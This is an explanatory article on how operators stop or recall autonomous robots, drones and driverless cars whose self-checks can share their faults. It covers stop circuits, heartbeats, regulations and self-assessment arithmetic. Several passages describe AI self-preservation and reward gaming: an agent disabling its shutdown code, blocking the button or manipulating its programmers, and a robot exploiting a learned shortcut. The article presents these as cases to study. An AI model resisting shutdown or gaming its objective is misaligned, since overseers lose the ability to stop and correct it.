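# Stop and recall commands for autonomous robots that cannot reliably judge their own malfunction

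## What is an override command, and where does the machine's own judgement enter?

An override command is an order from a person that takes precedence over whatever an autonomous machine, such as a warehouse truck, drone or household robot, is doing. "Autonomous" means that the machine selects its own movements for minutes or hours while nobody steers it. Operators usually keep some power to interrupt such machines, but how useful that power is depends on how the command takes effect. Some commands act on a switch, while others work only if the machine's software receives, interprets and acts on them, and that software may be the part that has malfunctioned.

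### Stop, recall and takeover

A stop ends the machine's motion or activity. Its best-known form is the emergency stop, the red button on a factory machine. *Safety of machinery* (2015), a design standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires that one human action be enough to trigger it. The emergency stop must also work at all times, override every other function in every operating mode, and stay in effect until someone resets it by hand. The designer must make sure that a person can decide to press the button without first thinking through the effects.

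The safe way to stop a robot depends on the machine. A wheeled robot on a level floor can be stopped safely by cutting its power. A humanoid would fall over without power, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines its safe state as balanced standing. The motors and balancing software therefore have to keep running after the stop.

A recall tells the machine to leave its task and go to a named place or state, which it must still be able to reach. The machinery regulation of the European Union (2026), which applies from 20 January 2027, separates stop and recall similarly. It covers "autonomous mobile machinery", machines that travel and work without an operator's permanent involvement, and provides for a remote supervisor. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or recall it by moving it to a safe position and a safe state. The remote link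 may allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area and the machine's protective devices are operational. Read literally, this condition applies even to the remote stop, which seems odd. ISO attaches no such condition to the emergency stop.

In a takeover, a person steers the robot. A typical requirement, from *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), is that the operator can override the automation and take partial or full manual control. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, adds a defined transition of control and a limit on how long the handover may take. Without these, the person and the program may both steer for a while, or neither may.

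### A robot in the wrong aisle

A wheeled inspection robot might drive along marked aisles in a factory and photograph pressure gauges, using a stored map that records which aisles it may use. It works out its position by counting the turns of its wheels and comparing its laser scans with the map. Roboticists call the result a belief, though the term doesn't imply that the robot has a mind. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) describes a method in which the belief is a probability for every place where the robot might be, and each wheel count or sensor reading updates it.

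Now the wheels slip on spilled coolant. They turn and the counter runs, but the robot barely moves. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (2022) describes this pattern in a stuck robot, whose wheels keep spinning while the position computed from them keeps changing. Suppose the estimate ends up three metres ahead of the robot. When the estimate reaches the entrance to a permitted aisle, the robot turns three metres too soon and heads for a packing area full of people. An operator on a gallery sees this happen, but the robot's estimate places it in the permitted aisle.

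Laser scans would often correct this, but not always. Fox and colleagues distinguish methods that track a robot from a known start, which typically cannot recover once they lose the position, from global methods such as their own, which can. A tracker may even reject the data that would correct it. *Split Covariance Intersection Filter Based Visual Localization With Accurate AprilTag Map* (2023) reports that in tests with a warehouse forklift, after one badly wrong position, the software discarded several later estimates because they disagreed with it. The forklift's developers added a way to restart the estimate, and it soon returned to normal. An inconsistent estimator can also keep producing output without its stated uncertainty rising. *Towards Resilient Autonomous Navigation of Drones* (2020) therefore includes a separate check for sudden jumps in position, though a slow drift might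 well pass that check too.

The EU regulation would also require a real robot of this kind to have an obstacle detector, work inside a protected enclosure, or both. That may well protect the packers, but the operator would rather not rely on it.

If the operator cuts power to the motors, the robot stops without using its position estimate. A "return to base" command relies on that estimate, so the robot would plan a route from the wrong location, turn in the wrong places, and perhaps drive deeper into the packing area. Joystick takeover falls between the two because it needs the radio link and the motor controller, but a person who can see the robot supplies the position.

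### What counts as a malfunction

A malfunction is any departure from intended behaviour, whatever the cause. ISO's standard lists the malfunction or failure of any part of a machine as one source of emergencies. That covers most malfunctions in a press or a lathe, but it is too narrow for a machine that perceives and plans. The inspection robot's parts all work, including its wheels, counter and scanner, but its model of the world is wrong.

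The objective can also be at fault. Suppose the developers trained the robot by rewarding it for the number of gauges it photographed per hour, and it learned to use the packing area as a short cut. Its parts are sound and its position estimate is correct, but nobody intended this behaviour. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) cite a real case of a system that met its stated goal in an unforeseen way. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

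Self-assessment is the machine's own estimate of whether it is working properly or will succeed at its task. Robots need this estimate because parts wear and conditions differ from those in which engineers validated the machine. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, built a self-assessment method for a simulated delivery robot. A quick statistical test compares the robot's observations with its model's predictions, and a mismatch triggers a new estimate of the robot's confidence in the task. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, state that a robot's confidence in itself is useful provided that it reflects how well the robot's models, data and algorithms fit the task.

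That condition can fail without any outward sign. In *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020) warn that a model may be incompetent in a new environment without detecting it, and they have their robot ask a person for help whenever it does not recognise its surroundings. The inspection robot would not ask, because its self-assessment uses the same position estimate as its driving, and that estimate places it in a familiar aisle and on schedule.

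### From noticing to standing still

Stopping a machine by command takes seven steps. A person must notice the trouble, decide to act and send a command. The machine must then receive the command, interpret it, accept it and carry it out. The table shows which of these steps need working onboard software for two commands to the inspection robot.

| Link | What happens | Hardware power cut: robot's software needed? | "Return to base": robot's software needed? |
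|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A person sees that something is wrong | No, if the person can see the robot directly | No, if the person can see the robot directly |
| Decide | The person judges that the robot should stop or leave | No | No |
| Send | The person presses a button or picks an order on a console | No | No |
| Receive | The signal reaches the robot | No: a circuit opens | Yes: communication software |
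| Interpret | The signal becomes a particular order | No: the signal has one meaning | Yes: command software |
| Accept | The order displaces the current task | No: nothing weighs the order | Yes: task software |
| Carry out | The robot comes to rest, or reaches its base | No: brakes or friction | Yes: position estimate, map, route planner, motor control |

A stop command can fail before software is involved because nobody gives it, even when that only takes pressing a button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt running systems, describes a fatal escalator accident in Somerville, Massachusetts. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom and the steps caught him, tightening his shirt around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten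 days later.

Noticing a malfunction can also depend on the machine. A supervisor who follows the inspection robot on a screen sees the position that the robot reports, and that position is in the permitted aisle. The EU regulation requires that the supervisor have a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, but a robot whose position estimate is wrong cannot report its true position. Other systems rely entirely on the robot to notice. ThriftyDAgger, a method that the *Physical AI* survey covers, requests human help when several versions of the robot's control policy disagree, or when a learned estimate puts the probability of failure high. If the versions agree on the same wrong action and the risk estimate stays low, the method does not request help.

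The next two links can fail even when the person has done everything right. During early tests for *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), a robot went out of radio range just before the STOP command would have reached it, and its motor controller kept executing the last message it had. Interpretation can also fail. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) analyses possible hazards, not recorded accidents, for a robot arm that assists at breast X-rays. One is a stop request that the system does not recognise, so the arm would keep moving while the patient asked it to stop. Possible causes include failed speech recognition, a missed input on the screen and a software error. The paper proposes at least one safety-rated stop path that is independent of the user interface.

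The machine's own judgement enters at the acceptance step. This step hardly exists in a simple machine. Soares and colleagues point out that programming a less powerful agent to shut down at the press of a button is straightforward. Acceptance becomes a separate step when the software checks an incoming order against its own information about the situation. Designers have reasonable grounds for allowing this check, since a robot ordered to reverse should not do so if someone is standing behind it. The EU regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor orders an action remotely. Those functions rely on the machine's own information, which may be wrong.

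Carrying out the order may need much of the machine or almost none of it, and one robot can offer both. The team behind *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) fitted its remotely operated robot with two stops. A wireless one makes the arms hold their position and removes power from the base, so that a person can push the robot aside. The other, on the robot's body, cuts the battery and shuts down everything, including the control computer. The wireless stop leaves the robot in a handier state but relies on arm controllers that still work. The one on the body does not, though somebody has to get close enough to press it. (How stop categories and radio links settle such details is a subject of its own.)

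### Inability, mistaken refusal and resistance

A malfunctioning machine can fail to carry out an override command in two ways, and the first is inability. For example, an inspection robot may accept "return to base" and then set off along the wrong route. Nothing in its software blocks the order, but carrying it out depends on the component that has failed.

The second is mistaken refusal, in which the machine rejects or postpones the command because its self-assessment shows no fault. Suppose the factory has a sensible rule that robots must not halt in a fire doorway, so the programmers let the robot finish crossing one before it obeys a stop sent through its software. If the drifted estimate places the robot in such a doorway when it is actually elsewhere, the software will apply the rule correctly to the wrong position, and the robot will keep rolling towards the packers. The same fault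 can therefore cause either failure, depending on which command the operator picks.

In deliberate resistance, by contrast, the machine acts to keep the command from arriving or having any effect. Soares and colleagues list what a sufficiently capable agent might consider: disabling its shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers, or building new agents that have no button. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine giving the machine the operator's view from the gallery. The robot that cannot find its base would then be able to find it, and the robot that postponed the stop would stop. A resisting agent could know exactly what its programmers want and still prevent it.

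The test works less well for a wrongly learned objective. A robot that has learned to value the short cut through the packing area already knows where it is, so telling it will not change its course. The distinction between mistaken refusal and resistance is less clear here, but a robot that only declines the order is still closer to mistaken refusal, because it leaves the command channel alone and a hardware stop will halt it.

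For most of the history of stop controls, designers did not need these distinctions because the machines made no assessment of their own that could conflict with a stop command. Perez traces legal requirements back to 1893, when the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. ISO (1996) defined the emergency stop as a function triggered by a single human action. The EU regulation keeps the old principle that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command.

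In a 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues considered a machine that does have such an assessment. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, including shutdown, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. The difficulty, they argued, is that an agent with almost any goal achieves more of it by staying switched on, even if its programmers consider the goal wrong. They also found it hard to define shutting down. An agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its heavy machinery at once, but dismantling the work first could keep parts of the agent running for days. They wrote that a system would ideally somehow understand that it may be flawed, and judged the field "not even close" to a formal account of such an agent.

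## How does a stop or recall command reach a robot and take effect?

Engineers can stop a machine that may misjudge its own condition by routing the stop around the part that does the judging. On most factory robots, the red emergency stop button opens an electrical circuit instead of sending a message to the main computer. While the robot runs, current flows through the button's closed contacts and holds a contactor closed. The contactor is a heavy relay that feeds the motors. Pressing the button breaks the current, a spring opens the contactor, and the motors lose power. Brakes often work similarly, with electricity holding them open and springs clamping them shut when it fails. A cut wire or a dead supply therefore has the same effect as pressing the button, so most faults in this circuit stop the machine.

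### Why there are two circuits

Some faults keep a machine running after someone presses the stop button. For example, a heavy current can weld a relay's contacts together, so that opening the button's circuit no longer cuts the power. Designers therefore run two circuits from the button, each able to cut the power alone, and add a safety relay that compares them. If only one circuit opens, the machine still stops, and the safety relay blocks a restart until someone repairs the other.

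Comparing the two circuits regularly matters about as much as having a spare. Suppose each circuit has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a year, independently of the other. If every fault is found and repaired in a yearly test, the chance that both circuits have failed by the end of a year is one in a million. If nobody compares them for ten years, each has about a one in a hundred chance of having failed, and the chance that both have failed is about one in ten thousand. These figures don't hold if both circuits run through the same cable, because crushing it can disable both at once.

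The stop bypasses the main computer because nobody can test that computer's software thoroughly enough. A navigation program is long, changes often and has far more possible states than anyone could test, whereas a relay circuit has only a handful. Many newer robots replace the relays with programmable safety controllers, which do run software. That software is short and separate from the navigation software, and it typically runs on two processors that check each other's results.

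ISO's emergency stop standard covers more than wiring. According to Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, the stop must also apply to the entire machine unless that would itself cause a hazard, and people must recognise the button without thinking, which is why it is red on a yellow background with no text. According to StandICT.eu's *ISO 13850:2015*, the standard's scope also allows the function to include reversing a motion, limiting it or shielding people from it. For example, rollers that have caught someone's hand should probably open, because stopping alone would leave the hand trapped.

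### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies to the company's robot arms. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest in a controlled way, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

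A category 0 stop needs the fewest working parts, but it isn't always the gentlest or shortest. A heavy machine without brakes keeps coasting. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a motor drive manual, warns users to keep everyone out of the machine's zone until it stops coasting. A category 1 stop can be quicker because the motors do the braking, and an arm can stay on its planned path while it slows.

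The drawback of a category 1 stop is that it depends briefly on the drives, the electronics that control the motors. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from the manual of ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes category 1 as the default setting, in which the motors brake the robot and the controller removes their power after about one second. Schneider Electric says the controlled braking is not itself a safety-relevant function in its drive. The dependable part of such a stop is therefore the final power cut. If the drives fail to brake, the machine may keep moving under power until then.

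Category 2 is riskier because a machine with live motors can start again if its control software malfunctions. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, says that operators may use categories 0 and 1 when there is danger but not category 2, which it reserves for changes of operating mode.

### How far the robot still travels

No stop is instantaneous. A robot covers some distance before its brakes engage and some more while they slow it:

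d = v·t + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t the delay between the command and the start of braking, and a the deceleration. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², travels 0.75 m during the delay and 0.56 m while braking, about 1.3 m in all.

Doubling the speed doubles the distance travelled during the delay and quadruples the braking distance, so the robot needs 3.75 m to stop. Slowing the robot near people therefore shortens the stop more than reducing the delay does. A slippery floor lengthens only the braking distance. The coolant that made the inspection robot's wheels spin would also make them slide, and if it halved the deceleration, the robot would need about 1.9 m to stop. The delay t also includes the operator's hesitation, so one second spent finding the button adds 1.5 m, which is more than the rest of the stop.

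### Robots that fall over without power

A wheeled robot on a level floor stops safely once its power is cut. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors correct its balance many times a second, and without them it falls roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a small lean doubles about every fifth of a second, so a robot leaning by two degrees when power is cut will hit the ground in under a second and a half. A 60 kg robot releases about 530 joules as it falls and could hit anyone within its own height of it. In practice, its knees would probably fold before it toppled this way.

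*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* treats balanced standing as the safe state. In the terms of IEC 60204-1, this is a category 2 stop, which wenglor excludes in an emergency. A designer can get closer to category 1 by having the robot crouch or kneel before its power goes off, but that takes longer, and the balancing software must work throughout. If that software has failed, the robot will fall whichever stop the operator chooses, and people will be safe only if they are far enough away.

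*ISO/NP 25785-1*, a proposal for new work that Britain's Manufacturing Technologies Association circulated, describes gaps in the existing standards. ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, its standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving about, and its standard for service robots excludes industrial sites. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* lists hazards that these standards don't cover, including falls, movements to recover balance, and contact with people while the robot walks.

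ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. By mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, a stage at which national bodies comment and much can still change. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. The draft covers industrial robots that could become unstable without power, and a second part will cover installing them in a workplace. The draft doesn't cover robots in homes, so it won't specify how a household humanoid should stop.

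### Stopping a machine by radio

A broken wire can stop the machine because it carries no current. Losing a radio stop command doesn't stop the robot, because the robot receives exactly what it would have received if nobody had pressed stop. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* describes a research robot that failed in this way when it went out of range and kept executing its last motor command.

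The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that the operator's unit sends several times a second to confirm the connection. Each message restarts a timer in the robot's receiver, which opens the motor circuit if the timer runs out. To stop the robot, the operator's unit can send an explicit stop command or stop sending the heartbeat. As with the wired button, the robot runs only while it receives a continuous signal, so a flat battery in the operator's unit also stops it.

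A shorter timeout stops the robot sooner after the link fails but causes more false stops. If messages come ten times a second and the timeout is 0.5 s, a robot that loses its link keeps driving for that half second before the ordinary delay begins, which increases the stopping distance in the example from 1.3 m to about 2.1 m. If one message in ten is lost at random, five in a row will go missing about eight times in a day of continuous running, causing a false stop each time. With a one-second timeout, ten in a row would have to go missing, which would happen about once in 35 years. Real losses come in bursts, for example when a robot drives behind a steel rack, so false stops with the longer timeout would be much more frequent than that, though still rarer than with the shorter one.

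A watchdog timer applies the same idea inside the robot. The robot's program must restart a small hardware timer at regular intervals, perhaps every tenth of a second. If the program crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the timer runs out and cuts the motor power or restarts the computer. This protection fails if a minor routine keeps restarting the timer while essential tasks hang, so a careful design restarts it only after every essential task has signaled that it is still running.

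Both devices detect missing signals. They don't catch the inspection robot's drifted position estimate, because the robot's program runs on schedule, its radio link is sound, and it restarts its watchdog on time while it drives towards the packers. Catching that fault takes a person watching the robot or a separate monitor that checks its movement.

### When the link to a drone fails

Cutting a drone's motors in flight makes it fall, so designers usually prefer it to keep flying when the heartbeat stops. The operator chooses the drone's response, called its lost-link behaviour, before take-off. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, can make the drone hold its position, return to its starting point, land where it is, or shut off its motors.

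Landing on the spot requires control of the drone's attitude and a rough estimate of its height. Returning requires a correct position estimate, a stored home point, an altitude that clears the obstacles in between, and enough battery for the trip. A return is in effect a recall that the operator issued in advance. It has the same weakness as "return to base" on the factory floor, and nobody can correct it because the link is down. The operator also chose the setting before anything went wrong, so landing on the spot may have been sensible over an empty field but a bad choice half an hour later over a road.

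Flight termination deliberately ends the flight. On larger drones and on rockets it uses its own radio receiver and its own battery, and it acts directly on the engine, on a parachute or, on some rockets, on an explosive charge. It doesn't need the autopilot to work or to agree. (Some rockets now carry a separate onboard unit that makes the decision from its own position sensors.)

Terminating a drone's flight also involves a stopping distance, because the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses its motors at height h falls for √(2h/g) seconds, where g is gravitational acceleration (9.8 m/s²), and keeps its forward speed. From 100 m at 15 m/s, it falls for 4.5 s and lands 68 m further on, so the operator has to terminate the flight at least that far inside the edge of the cleared area. A 5 kg drone would hit the ground with up to about 5,500 joules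 of kinetic energy, most of it from the fall. A parachute that slows it to 5 m/s would reduce this to about 60 joules but give the wind more time to carry it out of the area.

### The fallback stop of a driverless car

A driverless car can't safely cut its power at speed, and stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than driving on for another minute. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the industry's term "minimal risk condition" for the fallback, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. To reach it, the car may have to change lanes, find a gap at the roadside and pull in, which requires nearly all the abilities that ordinary driving does.

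The rules describe two kinds of remote staff. A remote driver brakes and steers the car in real time. A remote assistant does not drive, but may give the car information or a new goal, or alert the driving system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. An assistant who doubts the car's judgement therefore has to send the stop order to the same software that may be at fault. A remote driver relies less on that software but needs a fast link and good pictures. With a half-second delay, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 m/s) has moved nearly seven metres by the time the driver sees each picture.

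For tests without a driver on board, the manufacturer must monitor the link continuously over a redundant network and explain what the car does if the link degrades or fails. It must also describe a last-resort controlled stop for when the driving system can no longer reach a minimal risk condition on its own. The automatic fallback begins when the system detects a failure or leaves the conditions it was designed for, so a car that detects neither will keep driving until a person intervenes.

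The table orders the mechanisms by how much of the robot must still work for each to take effect. It also shows how a position error of several metres, like the inspection robot's, would affect each one.

| Mechanism | What must still work | Effect of a wrong position estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 stop | Stop circuit, brakes or friction | None |
| Flight termination by command | Separate receiver and battery, motor cut-off or parachute | None on the mechanism, though the operator may misjudge where the drone is |
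| Lost heartbeat or expired watchdog, wired to motor power | Timer and relay, brakes or friction | None, but the error doesn't set it off |
| Category 1 stop | The same circuit, plus motor drives until the machine rests | None |
| Balanced standing (category 2) | Motor drives and balancing software for as long as the robot stands | Little or none |
| Drone's preset return | Autopilot, position estimate, stored home point, battery | The drone flies to the wrong place |
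| Car's minimal risk condition at the roadside | Nearly the whole driving system | The car may stop in the wrong place |

### Who may give the command

Anyone can press the red emergency stop button on a factory machine, and ISO's standard is designed around this open access. The person who sees a sleeve caught in the rollers may be a cleaner or a visitor, and requiring a password would delay the stop when seconds matter. People sometimes press the button by accident or as a prank, but they have to be standing next to the machine to do so, and the result is usually a few minutes of lost work.

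Radio lets people stop a machine without standing next to it. Poland's railways have an emergency radio signal that halts trains remotely, and unauthorised people used it over a weekend in late August 2023. Nearly 100 trains stopped or ran late, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reports that 25 more trains were halted in four regions the following Tuesday. By then, police had arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer. Radio Poland reported that Adrian Furgalski, a railway expert, told the Polish news agency that nobody had modernised the system in 50 years. The signal had also been abused before. INTOSAI Journal's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes a state audit that examined unauthorised stop signals between 2020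 and 2023.

A spokesman for the rail operator said the false signals had not put passengers in danger, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. The charges against the suspects nevertheless referred to the danger of a traffic disaster and carried up to eight years in prison. The operator's view seems more plausible for the trains themselves, since a halted train is normally protected by the signals behind it. For comparison, the INTOSAI Journal article reports that in March 2022 a failure of the electronic traffic control systems, with no intruder involved, had knocked out control in 13 of the network's 23 railway departments.

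The Polish railways could tolerate a stop command that anyone could send, at least for a while, because a false stop mainly caused delays. But a false flight termination destroys the aircraft and may hurt someone below it, and a false stop could leave a car on a level crossing. The more damage a false stop can do, the stronger the case for authentication, meaning a check that the command comes from someone entitled to give it. Authentication, however, prevents bystanders from stopping the machine, relies on keys that can expire or go missing, and adds software that must work before the stop can take effect.

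A heartbeat avoids part of this dilemma. The robot runs only while it receives "still connected" messages, and it can require each one to carry a cryptographic signature so that a stranger cannot keep it running or take it over. Stopping it needs no signature, because pressing the button on the handset ends the messages. However, anyone who blocks the radio channel can also stop the robot, and the owner has to be able to accept that. Many designs combine an open button on the machine, for whoever is close enough to be hurt, with an authenticated channel for orders from further away. A recall should use the authenticated channel, since a false one could send the machine somewhere it can do damage.

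### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a general duty to provide a stop. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement suits robots well, because simply halting a robot may be unsafe.

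In July 2026, however, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duty and stopped it from applying directly to most robots. The general date had been 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, high-risk systems in listed fields of use such as employment and education now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into certain regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

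The second date is not the one for robots, because the same law moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. According to the recitals, the explanatory part of the amending law, systems under Section B are for most purposes not directly subject to the AI Act. Each sector's laws will incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14, "in due course". For machinery, the European Commission will do this through a further legal act. Until then, the safety requirements already in the machinery regulation apply in full to machines with AI, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out.

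Article 14's requirements may therefore apply to factory robots only through a copy in machinery law. Medical devices remain in Section A, so a robot arm that assists at breast X-rays would have to satisfy Article 14 itself from August 2028 if its software counts as high-risk.

The machinery regulation has its own rule on remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machinery. The rule is in section 3.2.4 of Annex III, according to HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment. The machine must also send the supervisor information and alerts, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers. Like the rest of the regulation, the rule doesn't apply until January 2027.

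The rule leaves out many of the machines in this section. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) excludes aircraft and most road vehicles as far as their own safety laws cover them, machines built for military or police use, and research machines in temporary laboratory use. It also excludes many household appliances, and whether a domestic humanoid counts as an appliance isn't obvious. (The word "recall" does appear in the regulation, but there it means getting a product back from its users.)

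California regulates recall orders for cars that run without a human operator on board, under section 38751 of its Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw), which took effect on 1 July 2026. Police, firefighters or emergency dispatchers may send the manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" that marks out an area, and within two minutes the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The manufacturer must also answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Both methods are much slower than an emergency stop. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 400 m in 30 seconds, so the telephone line will mostly help with cars that are already stopped and in the way.

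The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, and the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave. California's Department of Motor Vehicles first proposed a stricter rule. California DMV's *Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2025), an April draft, would have prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department agreed, and the adopted rules require only that the manufacturer issue the direction. A manufacturer that sends the order in ninety seconds has therefore met the deadline, even if one of its cars is stuck across a fire hose and cannot find a way to leave.

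## Why can a faulty machine not be trusted to recognise its own fault?

A driverless car starts its automatic fallback only if its software detects that something has gone wrong. This works when the fault leaves the detection software intact, such as when a camera fails and a separate program detects that the images have stopped. It doesn't work when a single fault damages both a function and the check meant to detect that damage, which is called a common-cause fault.

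### When the check shares the fault

A check compares two things, so it reveals an error only if the error affects them differently. Suppose the inspection robot checks itself by comparing the distance its wheels have turned with the distance between its last two position estimates. The position estimates also use the wheel counter, so if the wheels spin on coolant while the robot stands still, both distances grow together. The difference between them stays near zero, and the robot could pass the check.

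The part that a robot's working system shares with its self-check can be almost anything. A sagging power supply may shift both a sensor's reading and the reference voltage that the self-test compares it with. A wrong map misleads both the route planner and any program that uses the map to check the route. Running a program twice and comparing the results catches a stray memory error but not a programming mistake, because both runs repeat it.

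A wrong model of the world is especially hard to catch, because the machine also uses the model to predict how well it will do. Israelsen and Ahmed calculate a robot's confidence in a task from the rewards that its planner expects:

confidence ratio = E[max(R − r, 0)] / E[max(r − R, 0)]

R is the total reward, r is the least reward the user would accept, and E is the average over the possible outcomes in the planner's model. Suppose a delivery truck earns 10 points for arriving and loses 10 for failing, r is zero, and the planner estimates a 95% chance of arriving. The ratio is 9.5/0.5, or 19, which means high confidence. But if a flood has destroyed a bridge on the route, the true chance might be only 30%. A planner with the right map would then get 3/7, or about 0.43, while the truck's planner would still get 19 because its map still shows the bridge.

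Israelsen and Ahmed studied this measure and one other, assuming that the robot's model described the task perfectly. In a simulated delivery task with 255 participants, people who saw the robot's confidence reports made better decisions about when to send the truck. Checking the model itself is harder. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) list model quality as a separate part of a robot's confidence, but they give detailed calculations only for the two measures already studied. They also warn that it is generally difficult to tell whether an assessment of competence is correct.

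### Silence and plausible wrong answers

A unit that stops answering is fairly easy to detect. In *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) analyse networks in which a failed process produces no output. In these networks, a process that replies correctly must be working, but one that stays silent may have failed or may only be slow. Heartbeats and watchdog timers suit this kind of failure.

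Some faulty units keep sending plausible wrong answers, so a prompt reply does not show that a unit is working correctly. If the cable of an inspection robot's laser scanner comes loose, the scans stop and the software can detect the fault within a fraction of a second. But if a knock turns the scanner two degrees on its mount, the scans still arrive on time, and an object ten metres ahead appears about 35 cm to one side of its true position.

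Designers can make some faults produce no output instead of misleading output. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver discards any message that changed on the way. Two processors can compare results and shut down if they disagree. However, a checksum does not catch an answer that was already wrong when the sender computed the checksum, and comparing results does not catch an error in a program that both processors run.

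### How much an "all well" report is worth

Engineers measure a self-test by its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults it detects, with common faults counting for more than rare ones. In machine safety, coverage below 60% is rated as none, and 99% or more is rated as high. The figure is an average, so it can hide large differences between kinds of fault.

Suppose a robot develops a fault in 2% of its missions. Half of these faults leave the self-check intact, and it catches 90% of them. The other half also damage the self-check, which then catches only 10%, so it catches 50% of faults overall. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy missions. An operator watches the robot and orders a stop in 80% of faulty missions and 2% of healthy ones. Given the robot's true state, the operator's order doesn't depend on the self-check's result. These figures are invented, but the same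 arithmetic applies to any self-check. The table covers 10,000 missions.

| Missions | Healthy | Faulty, check intact | Faulty, check damaged | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,800 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| Self-check reports "all well" | 9,702 | 10 | 90 | about 1% |
| "All well", and the operator orders a stop | 194 | 8 | 72 | about 29% |

The "all well" report lowers the chance of a fault only from 2% to about 1%. An alarm is much more informative. It occurs in 100 faulty missions and 98 healthy ones, so it raises the chance of a fault to about 50%. Nine in ten of the faults that the check misses have damaged the check itself, so running it again will probably miss them again.

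The operator's stop order changes the estimate much more. Such an order is 40 times as likely in a faulty mission as in a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by 40 and raises the chance from about 1% to about 29%. The robot is still probably healthy, and whether it should stop depends on how much harm a needless stop would do compared with a missed fault.

Now suppose the robot's software assumes that the self-check catches 99% of all faults. It calculates that only 2 of the 200 faulty missions will pass the check and that the operator will stop 1.6 of those. Against 194 healthy missions with a stop order, this gives a 0.8% chance of a fault. The robot has used Bayes' rule correctly and given full weight to the operator's order. Its only mistake is using a miss rate of 1% when the real rate is 50%, which leads it to conclude that the operator is almost certainly wrong.

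A designer could arrive at a figure of 99% coverage in good faith. Engineers often measure coverage by creating faults on purpose, such as by unplugging a sensor or changing a value in memory, and counting how many the self-test catches. They can only test the faults they think of, and the easiest faults to create may well be ones that leave the self-test itself intact.

A robot's own log can't show how many faults its self-check misses. Suppose 200 faults occur over 10,000 missions and the check detects half of them. If the robot records every mission that passes the check as healthy, the log will contain 100 detected faults and no missed ones, which looks like perfect coverage. To find the other 100, somebody has to inspect robots that reported no problem.

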